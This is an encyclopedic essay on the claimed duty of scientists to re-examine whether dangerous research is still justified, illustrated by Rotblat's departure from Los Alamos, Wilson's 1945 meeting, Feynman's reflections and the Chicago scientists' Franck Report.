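# The Duty of Scientists to Re-examine the Justification for Dangerous Research

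## What the duty to re-examine asks of a scientist

The duty to re-examine is the claimed obligation of people on a dangerous project to check, as circumstances change, whether the reason for it still holds, and to act on the answer. Scientists and engineers usually start such work because they judge that the reason for it justifies the danger. A hostile government may be close to building the same weapon, for example, or an epidemic may be spreading for which no vaccine exists. The work then runs for years, during which the hostile government may give up or the epidemic may end, while the laboratory, the budget and the danger remain. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a 1981 BBC interview, the physicist Richard Feynman called it immoral that he had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat without ever reconsidering why.

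The original justification for a project is the reason a person or organisation gave for starting or joining it. It becomes a lapsed justification when a fact it rested on changes or proves false. A project with a lapsed justification may still be worth doing for another reason, but somebody has to find out whether it is. People disagree about whether scientists should do this. On one view, called the division of moral labour, scientists do the research and build things, while officials decide on their use and are responsible for it.

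### Dual-use research, weapons and AI

Advocates claim the duty for civilian research with harmful uses and for weapons work alike, though the two start from different places.

Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines it more exactly for biology, as research done for peaceful and beneficial purposes whose knowledge, methods or products someone could intentionally misuse to endanger the health of humans, animals, plants or the environment. WHO adds that the same principles apply in other sciences. It also notes that in discussions of technology, "dual-use" commonly describes items with both civilian and military applications. This sense differs from the first because an army can use an item such as an antibiotic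 without harming anyone, and civilians can also misuse research to cause harm, for example by poisoning people.

A weapon such as a hydrogen bomb is meant to do harm, so its justification differs from that of research that could be misused. Biologists who alter a dangerous virus argue that the medical benefit is large and that misuse is unlikely or preventable. People who build a weapon have to argue that the world is safer with it than without it, which nearly always means arguing about what an adversary is doing. The facts that can change therefore differ too. For the virus experiment, they include whether a safer method has appeared, whether the promised vaccine ever came, and whether the equipment needed to copy the work has become cheap. For the weapon, they are the adversary's programme, the course of the war and the plans for use. Biodefence research, in which scientists study biological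 weapons to protect people against them, shares features of both kinds of work, and WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) extends the same checklists to it.

Artificial intelligence fits the definitions less well. AI capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, for instance by finding a training method that lets a system write longer programs without error. Safety research is meant to make the systems safe, although some methods do both. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their products are civilian and have harmful uses, so "dual-use" is a reasonable label. But people also worry that a system will behave in ways its makers did not foresee and cause harm that nobody intended, and a definition based on intentional misuse leaves this out.

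Researchers on language technology disagree about whether dual use covers only intentional misuse. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), which reports on a survey in that field, chooses a broad definition by Hovy and Spruit over one by Kaffee and colleagues, who count only "intentional, harmful reuse". WHO concedes that traditional concepts of dual-use research in biology similarly overlook reckless and negligent misuse. The broader definition arguably suits the duty to re-examine better, because an accident can defeat a scientist's reason for continuing as thoroughly as a theft can.

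### The four steps

The duty breaks down into four steps:

1. State the reason for the project and the facts on which it rests.
2. Watch those facts.
3. When one of them changes, ask whether anyone would start the project today.
4. Act on the answer.

Existing codes of conduct contain pieces of all four, but they are fullest on the second.

The first step in re-examining a reason for dangerous research is to state it in a form that could turn out false. A reason such as "this work matters for national security" can hardly lapse, because nothing definite would count against it. The race argument, for example, holds that we must build a dangerous technology because a worse actor will otherwise have it first. Posner's Forbes opinion piece, *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, recalls the best-known instance, in which the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt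 in 1939 to encourage a nuclear weapons programme that would succeed before Germany's did. The argument depends on four claims: the rival is trying to build the technology; it can do so within the time that matters; our having it first would prevent or offset the harm the rival would do with it; and the technology would be less dangerous overall in our hands, even counting whatever danger the race itself adds. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and a scientist who has never separated them will have trouble noticing.

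For dual-use research, the equivalent is a comparison of benefit and risk. WHO wants reviewers from several disciplines to judge whether the risks are proportionate to the potential benefits and whether a less risky form of the research would do as well. How much this demands of scientists depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* summarises the position of the German Ethics Council, which favours the precautionary principle for the most worrying dual-use research: scientists must show that the work should go ahead and that they are carrying it out responsibly. On this view, a project whose justification has become doubtful should stop until someone restores the case for it, whereas it could continue if the burden were on its critics. Much disagreement about particular projects is about who bears this burden, because the evidence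 is seldom clear in either direction.

Scientists can review the facts on fixed dates or when an event calls for it, and WHO provides for both. Its checklist for scientists includes how often to reassess the work. Institutions and funders must then consider whether they agree with the interval, and new data or unexpected findings may call for changes between reassessments. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study that compared eight codes of conduct, lists routine assessment of one's own projects among the rules the codes propose. Most of this guidance concerns risk, but WHO also asks for updated analyses of benefit. These are essential to the duty to re-examine, because an experiment can lose its purpose over ten years even if its risk stays the same.

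Some people cannot watch the facts themselves. A technician on a secret programme cannot see what a foreign government's laboratories are doing. For her, this step means asking those who can, and noticing when they will not answer. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018) gives her some standing to ask. It lists helping to define the aims of the programmes they work on among researchers' responsibilities and rights, and it covers technicians, support staff and students, whatever the legal status of the employer. However, it is a recommendation to governments and gives nobody a claim against an employer who refuses to answer.

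The third step reopens a question that most people regard as closed. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Thomas Douglas (2014) describes the dual-use problem as arising when someone is considering whether to pursue a project likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, the knowledge could be used in both morally desirable and undesirable ways, and the risk of undesirable use is high enough to make it unclear whether the person may go ahead. Read literally, this applies to someone who has not yet decided. The duty to re-examine requires a person already doing the work to decide again whenever a fact that supported the decision no longer holds.

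The question "Would anyone start this today?" needs some care. The money and years already spent are no reason to continue, because they are gone whatever the team decides. But what the project has already produced does matter. A nearly finished vaccine costs less to complete than a new one. A freezer full of dangerous samples needs skilled staff even if the experiments stop. If knowledge has already spread, stopping may remove less risk than it seems to. A fairer question is whether a competent newcomer, with no reputation at stake in the project, would take it over in its present state for the reasons that exist now. The duty requires a team to ask this when something on the list from the first step has changed, but not every week, since that would leave little time for anything else.

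### What a scientist can do with the answer

A scientist who finds that the original justification has lapsed does not have to resign the same afternoon.

A scientist can continue for a new reason if she argues for it openly. The new reason should be strong enough to have justified the project by itself, and she should present it to people who are free to object. Otherwise the duty to re-examine would have little force, because people who want to finish what they have begun easily find new reasons. An essay in Scientific American quotes Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project, as saying that people build the thing first and then "find some justification for having produced it".

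A scientist can object internally, to the head of the project, an ethics committee or the funder. WHO's principles commit scientists to report work that may be illegal, unethical or unsafe, and call for fair and confidential reporting procedures. A project whose justification has lapsed may not appear to be any of these, because it can still be lawful, well run and compliant with every safety rule. Someone who wants to raise the problem may find that the reporting form has no category for it.

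Slowing or narrowing the work is appropriate when the reason for it has weakened but not disappeared, or when the facts are still uncertain. The team can drop its most dangerous experiment, switch to a less harmful organism (an option WHO's checklist explicitly mentions), or pause until better information arrives. When a whole field agrees to pause a defined kind of research temporarily, the pause is called a moratorium.

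Speaking publicly brings in people who have no stake in the project, but it carries risks. *Nuclear Parallels*, an essay on biosafety, quotes Rotblat's appeal to make whistle-blowing part of the scientist's ethos and his warning that the reprisals may be very heavy. Secrecy laws may also forbid speaking out, and a careless disclosure could spread the knowledge that makes the project dangerous.

A scientist who leaves a project stops contributing to it, but she also loses her access to the facts and most of her influence over colleagues. Leaving is also open to the replaceability argument, which holds that one person's refusal changes nothing because someone else will do the work. The order of these actions matters because she can no longer object from inside once she has left. But if she objects for years and never leaves, she may end up being used as evidence that the project tolerates dissent.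 Her rank matters too, since a director has the power to stop a programme that a doctoral student mostly lacks.

Re-examination can end in a decision to continue the research with less risk. Suppose that chemists in a government laboratory are developing an antidote to a nerve agent because a neighbouring state has a stockpile of it. To test the antidote, they make small amounts of the nerve agent, which someone could steal. In the fourth year, inspectors confirm that the neighbour has destroyed its stockpile, so the original justification lapses. The chemists ask whether a newcomer would take on the project now. They conclude that she would, because the antidote also works against certain pesticides that attack the body in the same way and kill farm workers every year. They present this reasoning and the poisoning figures to the ministry and an outside panel, and both agree. The nerve agent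 is no longer needed, because the chemists can test the antidote against the pesticides. They therefore continue developing the antidote but destroy their supply of the nerve agent, which they would have kept if they had not re-examined the project.

### How it differs from other duties of scientists

Codes of conduct deal more with whether to begin research than with whether to continue it. In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, declared that scientists should refuse research "that has only harmful consequences for humankind". Academies from more than 60 countries endorsed the statement, which *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reprints in part. Few projects fail this test, since even a bomb has some purpose that its builders think good. The duty to re-examine applies even to projects that honestly passed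 a much stricter test when they began. Another clause in the statement, that scientists should always bear in mind the potential consequences of their research, comes closer to this duty.

The duty not to publish concerns who learns of a result. Kuhlau and colleagues, quoted in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, list it alongside duties to limit access to dangerous materials and to report activities of concern. Journals share the task. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* records a September 2025 meeting at which publishers and editors compared how they identify and handle risky papers. This duty is separate from the duty to re-examine, since a scientist can withhold a paper and still continue a project that has lost its purpose, or leave the project and publish everything. Re-examination can also happen while the experiment can still be cancelled, whereas by the time an editor sees a manuscript,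 the experiment is over and the altered organism exists. After publication, as *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* points out, it is nearly impossible to control who has the information, and discussion of risks and benefits nearly always comes too late.

An essay in Physics World proposes a code for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath and calls for them to be fully accountable for their actions. Blame and accountability of this kind usually follow a result, but the duty to re-examine applies earlier. A scientist can fulfil it and still do harm if she checks the facts carefully, continues for good reasons and turns out to be wrong. She may then owe an explanation, or help to the victims. Another scientist neglects the duty if he never asks whether his work is still justified, even if he is lucky and causes no damage because the weapon is never used or the virus never leaves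 the freezer.

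## Los Alamos after Germany dropped out of the race, 1944–45

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs. Its original justification was that Germany might build one first. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. By the end of 1944 the project's leaders had strong evidence that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The work went on, and historians know of only one scientist who left Los Alamos because of that news.

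### The fear of a German bomb

The fear of a German bomb was strongest among physicists who had fled Europe. They included Szilard and Einstein, as well as Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who raised the alarm in Britain. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein dates the peak of American concern to the middle of 1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before any American bomb would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work, but he assumed, correctly, that German physicists understood as much as his own colleagues did. The warning also helped him argue for speeding up his own programme.

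At about the same time, the Germans concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort that they could hardly sustain, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept a modest reactor research programme. The first claim in the race argument, that the rival is trying to build the weapon, therefore became false almost exactly when the United States moved from research to production. The Allies did not know this in 1942, and the scientists who joined then had good reason to fear a German bomb.

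Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Liverpool in 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. That August he visited Poland and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein would not decide for him but said that he himself would not do it, Rotblat recalled in a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin (transcribed in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Germany's rapid conquest of Poland overcame Rotblat's scruples. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) wrote that he worked on the bomb for deterrence, believing Germany would not dare to use one if the Allies could retaliate with their own. He never meant the Allies to use theirs, even against Germany.

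A scientist who had joined only to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb could easily check whether that reason still applied, because it depended on Germany having a bomb. A scientist who had joined to help win the war had a broader reason, which still applied after Germany failed to build a bomb, as long as any enemy was fighting.

Oppenheimer wanted Isidor Rabi, a physicist at a radar laboratory in Massachusetts, as associate director at Los Alamos. Rabi refused, partly because he doubted from the outset that the bomb would help win the war. "We could lose it with insufficient radar," he explained, as quoted in Lamperti's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (2012). He had compared the project with the other work he could do against Germany, while most of his colleagues compared it only with the prospect of a German bomb. His wife also did not want to move, and he had disliked bombing since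 seeing pictures of the Japanese attack on Shanghai, because bombs fall on the just and the unjust alike. He still visited Los Alamos and advised the scientists there, and he later accepted that the atomic bombings had helped end the war quickly. According to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*, a few physicists, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, kept away altogether.

### How the justification lapsed

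By the end of 1943, British intelligence officers had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. They could track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, too easily, and they saw no sign of the factories needed to build a bomb. They told the Americans, and in January 1944 Groves replied to Field Marshal John Dill. He agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but said he could not treat this conclusion as final while there were definite possibilities that it was wrong. For example, Germany might have enough uranium, and its scientists had taken an early interest in the problem.

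Groves was placing the burden of proof on anyone who thought the threat had gone. He had a reason, since a mistake could have left Hitler with the only atomic bomb in the world. But it is very hard to prove that a secret laboratory does not exist, so his standard allowed the German threat to justify the project until Allied troops had searched all of Germany. Other officials had already begun to speak differently. Nuclear Secrecy compares two briefings that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, gave to members of Congress in 1944. In February he said that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, and in June he said that it had been in a serious race early on.

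The most direct evidence came from Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories, papers and scientists. In November 1944 its agents reached Strasbourg, where Germany had placed several leading physicists at the university. The Concord Review's *a german bomb* (2023) describes them searching offices and homes and pulling unburned scraps of scientific papers from a stove chimney. Their main target, Heisenberg's collaborator Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was away, but he had left his calculations and letters behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the mission's scientific work, concluded by the end of the month that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Neither he nor Groves felt certain until the spring, when the mission had captured the remaining German scientists and equipment. Germany surrendered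 on 8 May 1945.

Groves's biographer, Robert Norris, commented on Wellerstein's blog that Groves tried to keep the news about Germany from spreading among the scientists so that they would keep working. Lamperti writes that nobody shared the Alsos findings with Los Alamos, although people there came to understand the conclusion. They could also have worked out much of it themselves. Soon after he arrived, Rotblat reasoned that if the Americans needed such vast factories and so many people, Germany could hardly manage the same while losing a war on two fronts. The inference was strong but not conclusive, because Germany might have found a method that needed fewer resources, and Wellerstein notes that Oppenheimer never ruled this out. A physicist at Los Alamos in December 1944 therefore had good reason to doubt the German threat but no official confirmation that it was gone, and confirmation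 became unnecessary when Germany surrendered the following May.

### The second purpose

After his findings at Strasbourg, Goudsmit remarked to an army major who worked for Groves that it was wonderful the Germans had no bomb, since now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The major answered that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it. Lamperti recounts the exchange from Goudsmit's memoir.

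Some of the project's planners had been considering Japan as a target since 1943. On 5 May 1943 Groves and four other members or advisers of the Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project, discussed where to use the first bomb. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, reports from Groves's minutes that most of them favoured a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, a Pacific island base. One general suggested Tokyo. The others wanted deep water so that the enemy could not easily recover a bomb that failed to explode, and they chose a Japanese target because they thought the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from such a bomb.

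When Makhijani took an interest in this record in February 1995, surviving scientists told him they had known nothing of it. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed by the choice and the reasons for it. He had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, remembered the same assumption, and David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's assistant and the laboratory's historian, said the scientists had no idea.

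It is less clear how much the 1943 discussion proves. Makhijani himself calls it a blue-sky exercise, held when nobody could say what would be at Truk by the time a bomb existed. Official historians of the atomic programme also saw the choice of the B-29, a bomber the air force never intended for Europe, as a sign that Japan was already the target. But a simpler explanation for rejecting the British alternative is that the head of the army's air forces insisted on an American aircraft. In August 1943 the same committee still thought that Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war went on too long. Wellerstein, answering a reader, mentions indications that Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany had one been ready in early 1945.

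Later documents identify Japan more firmly as the target. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration", and their summary did not mention Germany as a target. In April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Groves may have exaggerated how settled the matter had been, but his statement is consistent with a plan that never depended on a German bomb.

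Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind as the target. No American official expected a Japanese atomic bomb, so a bomb for use on Japan could not be a deterrent. A scientist who joined to deter Germany could thus find that her reason for joining no longer applied, while her employer still had a reason that nobody had told her. Makhijani asks how many scientists would have left in 1943 if they had known, and concludes that nobody can say.

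### Rotblat leaves

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in early 1944 as a member of the British team. Groves had to make an exception for him because he kept his Polish citizenship. He lodged at first with the team's leader, Chadwick, and Groves sometimes came to dinner. *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the 1985 essay published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes one such evening in March 1944, when Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying each day in the war against Germany, and he felt that the remark betrayed an ally.

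Rotblat also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who used to come to his room at eight in the morning to listen to the BBC news. Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. Until then, Rotblat told Sherwin, he had thought only about stopping Germany, not about what the bomb would do to the world after the war.

Late in 1944 Chadwick passed on intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. The security officers at Los Alamos responded with a thick file of claims that he was a Soviet spy who planned to parachute into Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He had visited a woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. The other claims were invented, and because the agents had written down dates, he could show that he had been elsewhere. The chief of security conceded that the file was worthless but forbade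 him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom the outbreak of war had trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

In the essay, Rotblat asks why colleagues who had joined because of Germany did not leave as well. The most common reason he found was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. These scientists thought that any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their worries until peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would harm their careers. Rotblat wrote that all three groups belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that the majority had no such scruples and were happy to let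 others decide how the bomb would be used.

That last attitude is the division of moral labour. The argument about American lives is more than an excuse, since it offers a new reason for the work that does not depend on a German bomb. Neither curiosity nor career could have justified the project to an outsider. Rotblat could not discuss his reasons with colleagues once he had asked to leave, so he drew his list from earlier conversations and from much later ones. It shows what people told him, but he could not count how many held each view.

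### How well his account holds up

Rotblat did not publish this story until 1985, and he warned at the start of the essay that leaving out personal matters did not mean they were unimportant. His biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks they mattered a good deal. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports a talk in which Brown argued that the British had partly pushed Rotblat out. Several French scientists who had worked for the project in Canada wanted to go home after the Allies freed Paris and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves objected, and a diplomatic quarrel followed. It then suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing the non-British members of his team, including Rotblat.

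This is plausible, but the dates limit how much it can explain. Wellerstein dates the start of the French quarrel to December 1944, and Lamperti says Rotblat left Los Alamos on the 8th of that month. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had decided to leave after a conversation with Chadwick in October. If these dates are right, the quarrel helps to explain why his superiors let him go but not why he asked. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) also quotes Chadwick on the "very obvious advantages" of having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where he could revive the physics department and collate the data that British scientists brought home from America. Brown now calls the departure far more complicated than the 1985 account, "but no less noble".

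The October date is disputed. Sherwin pointed out that it came before Alsos reached Strasbourg, and asked whether Rotblat was sure. Rotblat said he was, explaining that Chadwick heard about secret intelligence early and had once asked him to calculate whether Germany could shell London with radioactive material from the French coast. (Rotblat found that the Germans could not make enough.) British intelligence had written off the German programme a year before, so Chadwick did not need to learn this from Alsos. In a 2005 letter to The New York Review of Books, a correspondent who had exchanged e-mails with Rotblat linked Chadwick's news to Strasbourg instead. That would leave barely two weeks for the request, the spy file and its refutation, so October seems more likely.

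Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) raises a broader doubt, citing papers that are inconsistent with parts of the account. Rotblat wrote that he had packed all his documents into a box, that Chadwick had helped him put it on a train in Washington, and that it had vanished before New York. Yet the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge holds many of his papers from Los Alamos. He also misremembered when he arrived there. He told Sherwin it was January 1944, but Norris found him in Groves's appointment book in Washington on 25 February, on his way to Los Alamos. These errors are a reason for caution about details that rest on his word alone, such as the exact wording of Groves's remark, but they do not cast doubt on the fact that he left or suggest a different motive.

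Norris also asked why Rotblat stayed until December if he was so shocked in March. He used Groves's travel records to place the dinner most probably at the end of March, about eight months before Rotblat left. Another reader replied by citing a 1998 interview in which Rotblat said he had seen from the beginning that his presence was not really justified, but could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. Rotblat told the correspondent of The New York Review of Books that Groves's remark had shocked him but had not made him leave. His account is at least consistent, since the remark was about what the Americans might do with the bomb and his reason for staying depended on what the Germans were doing. He acted within days of hearing that the Germans had stopped.

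Rotblat spent most of 1944 on work he already thought poorly justified, because there was still a small chance that Germany would build a bomb. Groves used the same chance to justify continuing the whole project. Rotblat needed much less evidence than Groves to be persuaded that the threat was gone, but for months both men continued because they could not rule it out.

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds. Lamperti and Marnham both call him the only scientist to leave, but the evidence does not support that stronger claim, because security officers made him hide his reason and could have done the same to someone else. Rotblat had worked in the cyclotron group under the physicist Robert Wilson, yet about 25 years after the first test, Wilson wrote that at least one scientist might have been expected to leave and that he regretted not leaving himself.

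Leaving was easier for Rotblat than for most. He answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, and had a university post waiting in Liverpool. Because he kept silent, his departure could not prompt anyone else to reconsider, and the work did not slow. According to Brown, he continued for some years to teach nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's own atomic programme. He also campaigned in public during those years. Lamperti dates his work for peace from 1946, when he helped organise the British Atomic Scientists Association, which set out to educate the public about nuclear questions. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

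### Wilson's meeting

Some scientists asked the question openly. Wilson, who had been a pacifist before the war, headed the laboratory's research division. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", the laboratory's word for the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with army intelligence. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to come.

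About twenty people met in the cyclotron building. Wilson remembered that it was very cold, but could date the meeting only to between January and April 1945. Germany had not yet surrendered, but everyone expected it to, and the group discussed why they were still making a bomb when the war was already won.

Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. Delegates from the Allied countries were to meet in San Francisco on 25 April to set up the United Nations. He argued that if they did so without knowing that atomic bombs were possible, their plans for peace would already be out of date. Any country could eventually build such bombs. The scientists also suspected that the army would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone demonstrated it dramatically. They agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it so that governments could plan for it.

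In 1982 Wilson introduced this conclusion with the words "We came to the rationalization". Not much should be read into "rationalization", since he used the word in passing 37 years later and then set out the argument with some sympathy. The argument had real merits as a reason for continuing. It did not depend on Germany, it was about preventing a later war, and Oppenheimer made it to people who could argue back, although he was also their director.

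The argument the meeting accepted, however, rested on two assumptions that the scientists could have checked as the months passed. The first was that the bomb would be ready in time for the United Nations conference. On 23 April, two days before the conference opened, Groves told Stimson that there was no longer any hope of having an implosion bomb in late spring. The delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, and the first test took place on 16 July. One could still argue that late knowledge of the bomb was better than none, but that is a weaker argument. The second assumption was that the government would demonstrate the weapon. Wilson wanted a demonstration in an uninhabited place, as did people at the Chicago laboratory, where scientists later petitioned and voted on how to use the bomb. Nobody at the meeting controlled that decision, and the army major had already told Goudsmit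 that the United States would use the bomb if it had one.

No record shows that the group met again to ask whether its new reason still held. The reason may have been an honest justification in the winter, but it had become a rationalization by the summer because the people who relied on it had stopped checking it.

Wilson's recollections are hard to reconcile. In the passage written about 25 years after the test, he said that when Germany was defeated, he never thought of re-examining his work and none of his friends raised the idea. Yet his meeting had been about exactly that. Perhaps he and his friends felt they had settled the matter before the surrender and so did not reopen it in May. Lamperti quotes him as saying that nobody slowed down after the German defeat and that he could not understand why he had not stopped.

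### Feynman's answer

Richard Feynman, then in his twenties, worked in Bethe's theoretical division. He had joined because the Germans were a danger, and he admitted in the 1981 BBC interview that their defeat did not once prompt him to reconsider. His failure differed from that of the scientists on Rotblat's list, who had at least found reasons to carry on. Feynman had forgotten that his decision depended on the German threat, so he neither rejected the question of whether to continue nor put it off until after the test.

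Richard Feynman blamed the work itself. He explained that people start for a good reason, and then the effort of accomplishing something becomes a pleasure, "and you stop thinking, you know, you just stop." *Hiroshima and Nagasaki at Sixty* (The New Atlantis, 2005), which quotes his explanation from a history of the bomb, concludes that scientists absorbed in discovery cannot be trusted with policy, and that policy belongs to statesmen and citizens. But citizens knew nothing of the project, and the officials who did know continued it even though they had learned before most of the scientists that the German threat was fading.

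## Chicago scientists and the use of the bomb, 1945

By early 1945, the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its wartime work, and its scientists began to discuss what should happen to the bomb. They wrote up their conclusions as a group and sent them to the government. They considered how the United States should use the weapon but hardly discussed whether anyone should still be building it.

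### Why Chicago and not Los Alamos

Chicago's scientists had built the first reactor, designed the larger reactors that made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and found a way to extract the plutonium. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) write in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* that some of them began thinking about the future once these tasks were complete. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, contrasts this with Los Alamos, where people were still racing to assemble the weapon. Wilson's meeting at Los Alamos had no known follow-up, but people at Chicago could keep discussing the bomb for months.

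The army ordered the Chicago scientists to meet only in groups of two or three. Younger physicists held seminars anyway. One later recalled that they had not known that senior colleagues, including Leo Szilard and James Franck, were discussing the same problems.

Szilard also tried to reach President Roosevelt, writing a memorandum in March 1945 which warned that atomic bombs might leave the United States less safe after the war. Roosevelt died before seeing him, so Szilard took the memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State. Szilard remembered Byrnes thinking that an American bomb would make the Russians more manageable in Eastern Europe, a reason for having the bomb that was unrelated to Germany.

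Stimson, the Secretary of War, had meanwhile set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy, with a Scientific Panel of four physicists. On 1 June the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory and sat on the panel, briefed his staff the next day. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* attributes the burst of activity that followed to this briefing. Byers thinks Compton told the staff that the committee existed but not what it had recommended. If so, they did not know that the committee had already made the choice they were trying to influence.

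### The Franck Report

Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven that finished its report on 11 June. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, began with the hope that the United States could keep the bomb to itself. They thought it could not. Russian physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, and so large a country almost certainly had uranium. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight or ten to draw level. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.)

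A larger stockpile would not make the country safe either. An enemy with fewer bombs might be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding them in American cities in advance. The only physical protection the committee could think of was to scatter the country's industry and population, which it admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

The remaining option was an international agreement. Franck and his colleagues believed that every government, including the Soviet one, had reason to want an agreement, and that only mistrust prevented it. If the United States built the bomb in secret and dropped it without warning, they reasoned, other countries would hardly trust its proposal to abolish the weapon. Army censors later inked out a sentence on this point, which Wellerstein's *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* recovers from an original copy. The committee wrote that it feared other nations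 would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is not quite sure of the word "nascent".

The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, as the wartime allies were called. The United States could then offer to renounce the weapon if other countries joined in controlling it. One method of control was to ration uranium ore so that no country could separate enough material for bombs. A second would let countries produce freely but account for every pound of uranium mined. Both needed real inspection, because no nation could risk its existence by trusting other nations to keep a signed agreement. The committee did not rule out bombing Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

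The report also considered what to do if an agreement on control looked unlikely. In that case, the committee advised against even an early demonstration, because it would start the arms race sooner. It wanted the country to stay quiet and extend its lead by building more bombs, which could give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years. The Chicago scientists had reconsidered how and when to reveal the weapon, but they had not concluded that the work should end.

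The Chicago scientists knew that their original justification had gone. They expected the complaint that scientists who had started the weapon were now reluctant to use it, and answered that fear of Germany had been the compelling reason for working so fast. Byers mentions some discussion at Chicago of forgoing even a test explosion, but the report did not ask for that. One possible explanation is that the Chicago scientists had largely finished their part of the project and could no longer halt it by stopping work.

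The Chicago scientists also answered the argument that Congress and the public would want a return on the money spent. They pointed out that Americans had paid for stocks of poison gas and did not want to use them, so the public could accept that some weapons were only for extreme emergencies. Officials also worried about their own reputations. Byers quotes Groves's record of a 27 March talk with the Under Secretary of War, in which Groves said that flinching from using the bomb would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that they would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

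### The Scientific Panel's reply

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Compton attached a note complaining that the report ignored both the lives the bomb would probably save and the warning its use would give the world. The first complaint was unfair, because Franck's committee had mentioned saving American lives and argued that a loss of trust abroad might outweigh it.

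The panel consisted of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. Their reply of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it. They reported that their colleagues disagreed about a demonstration, but they could propose none likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in solving the political, social and military problems the bomb created.

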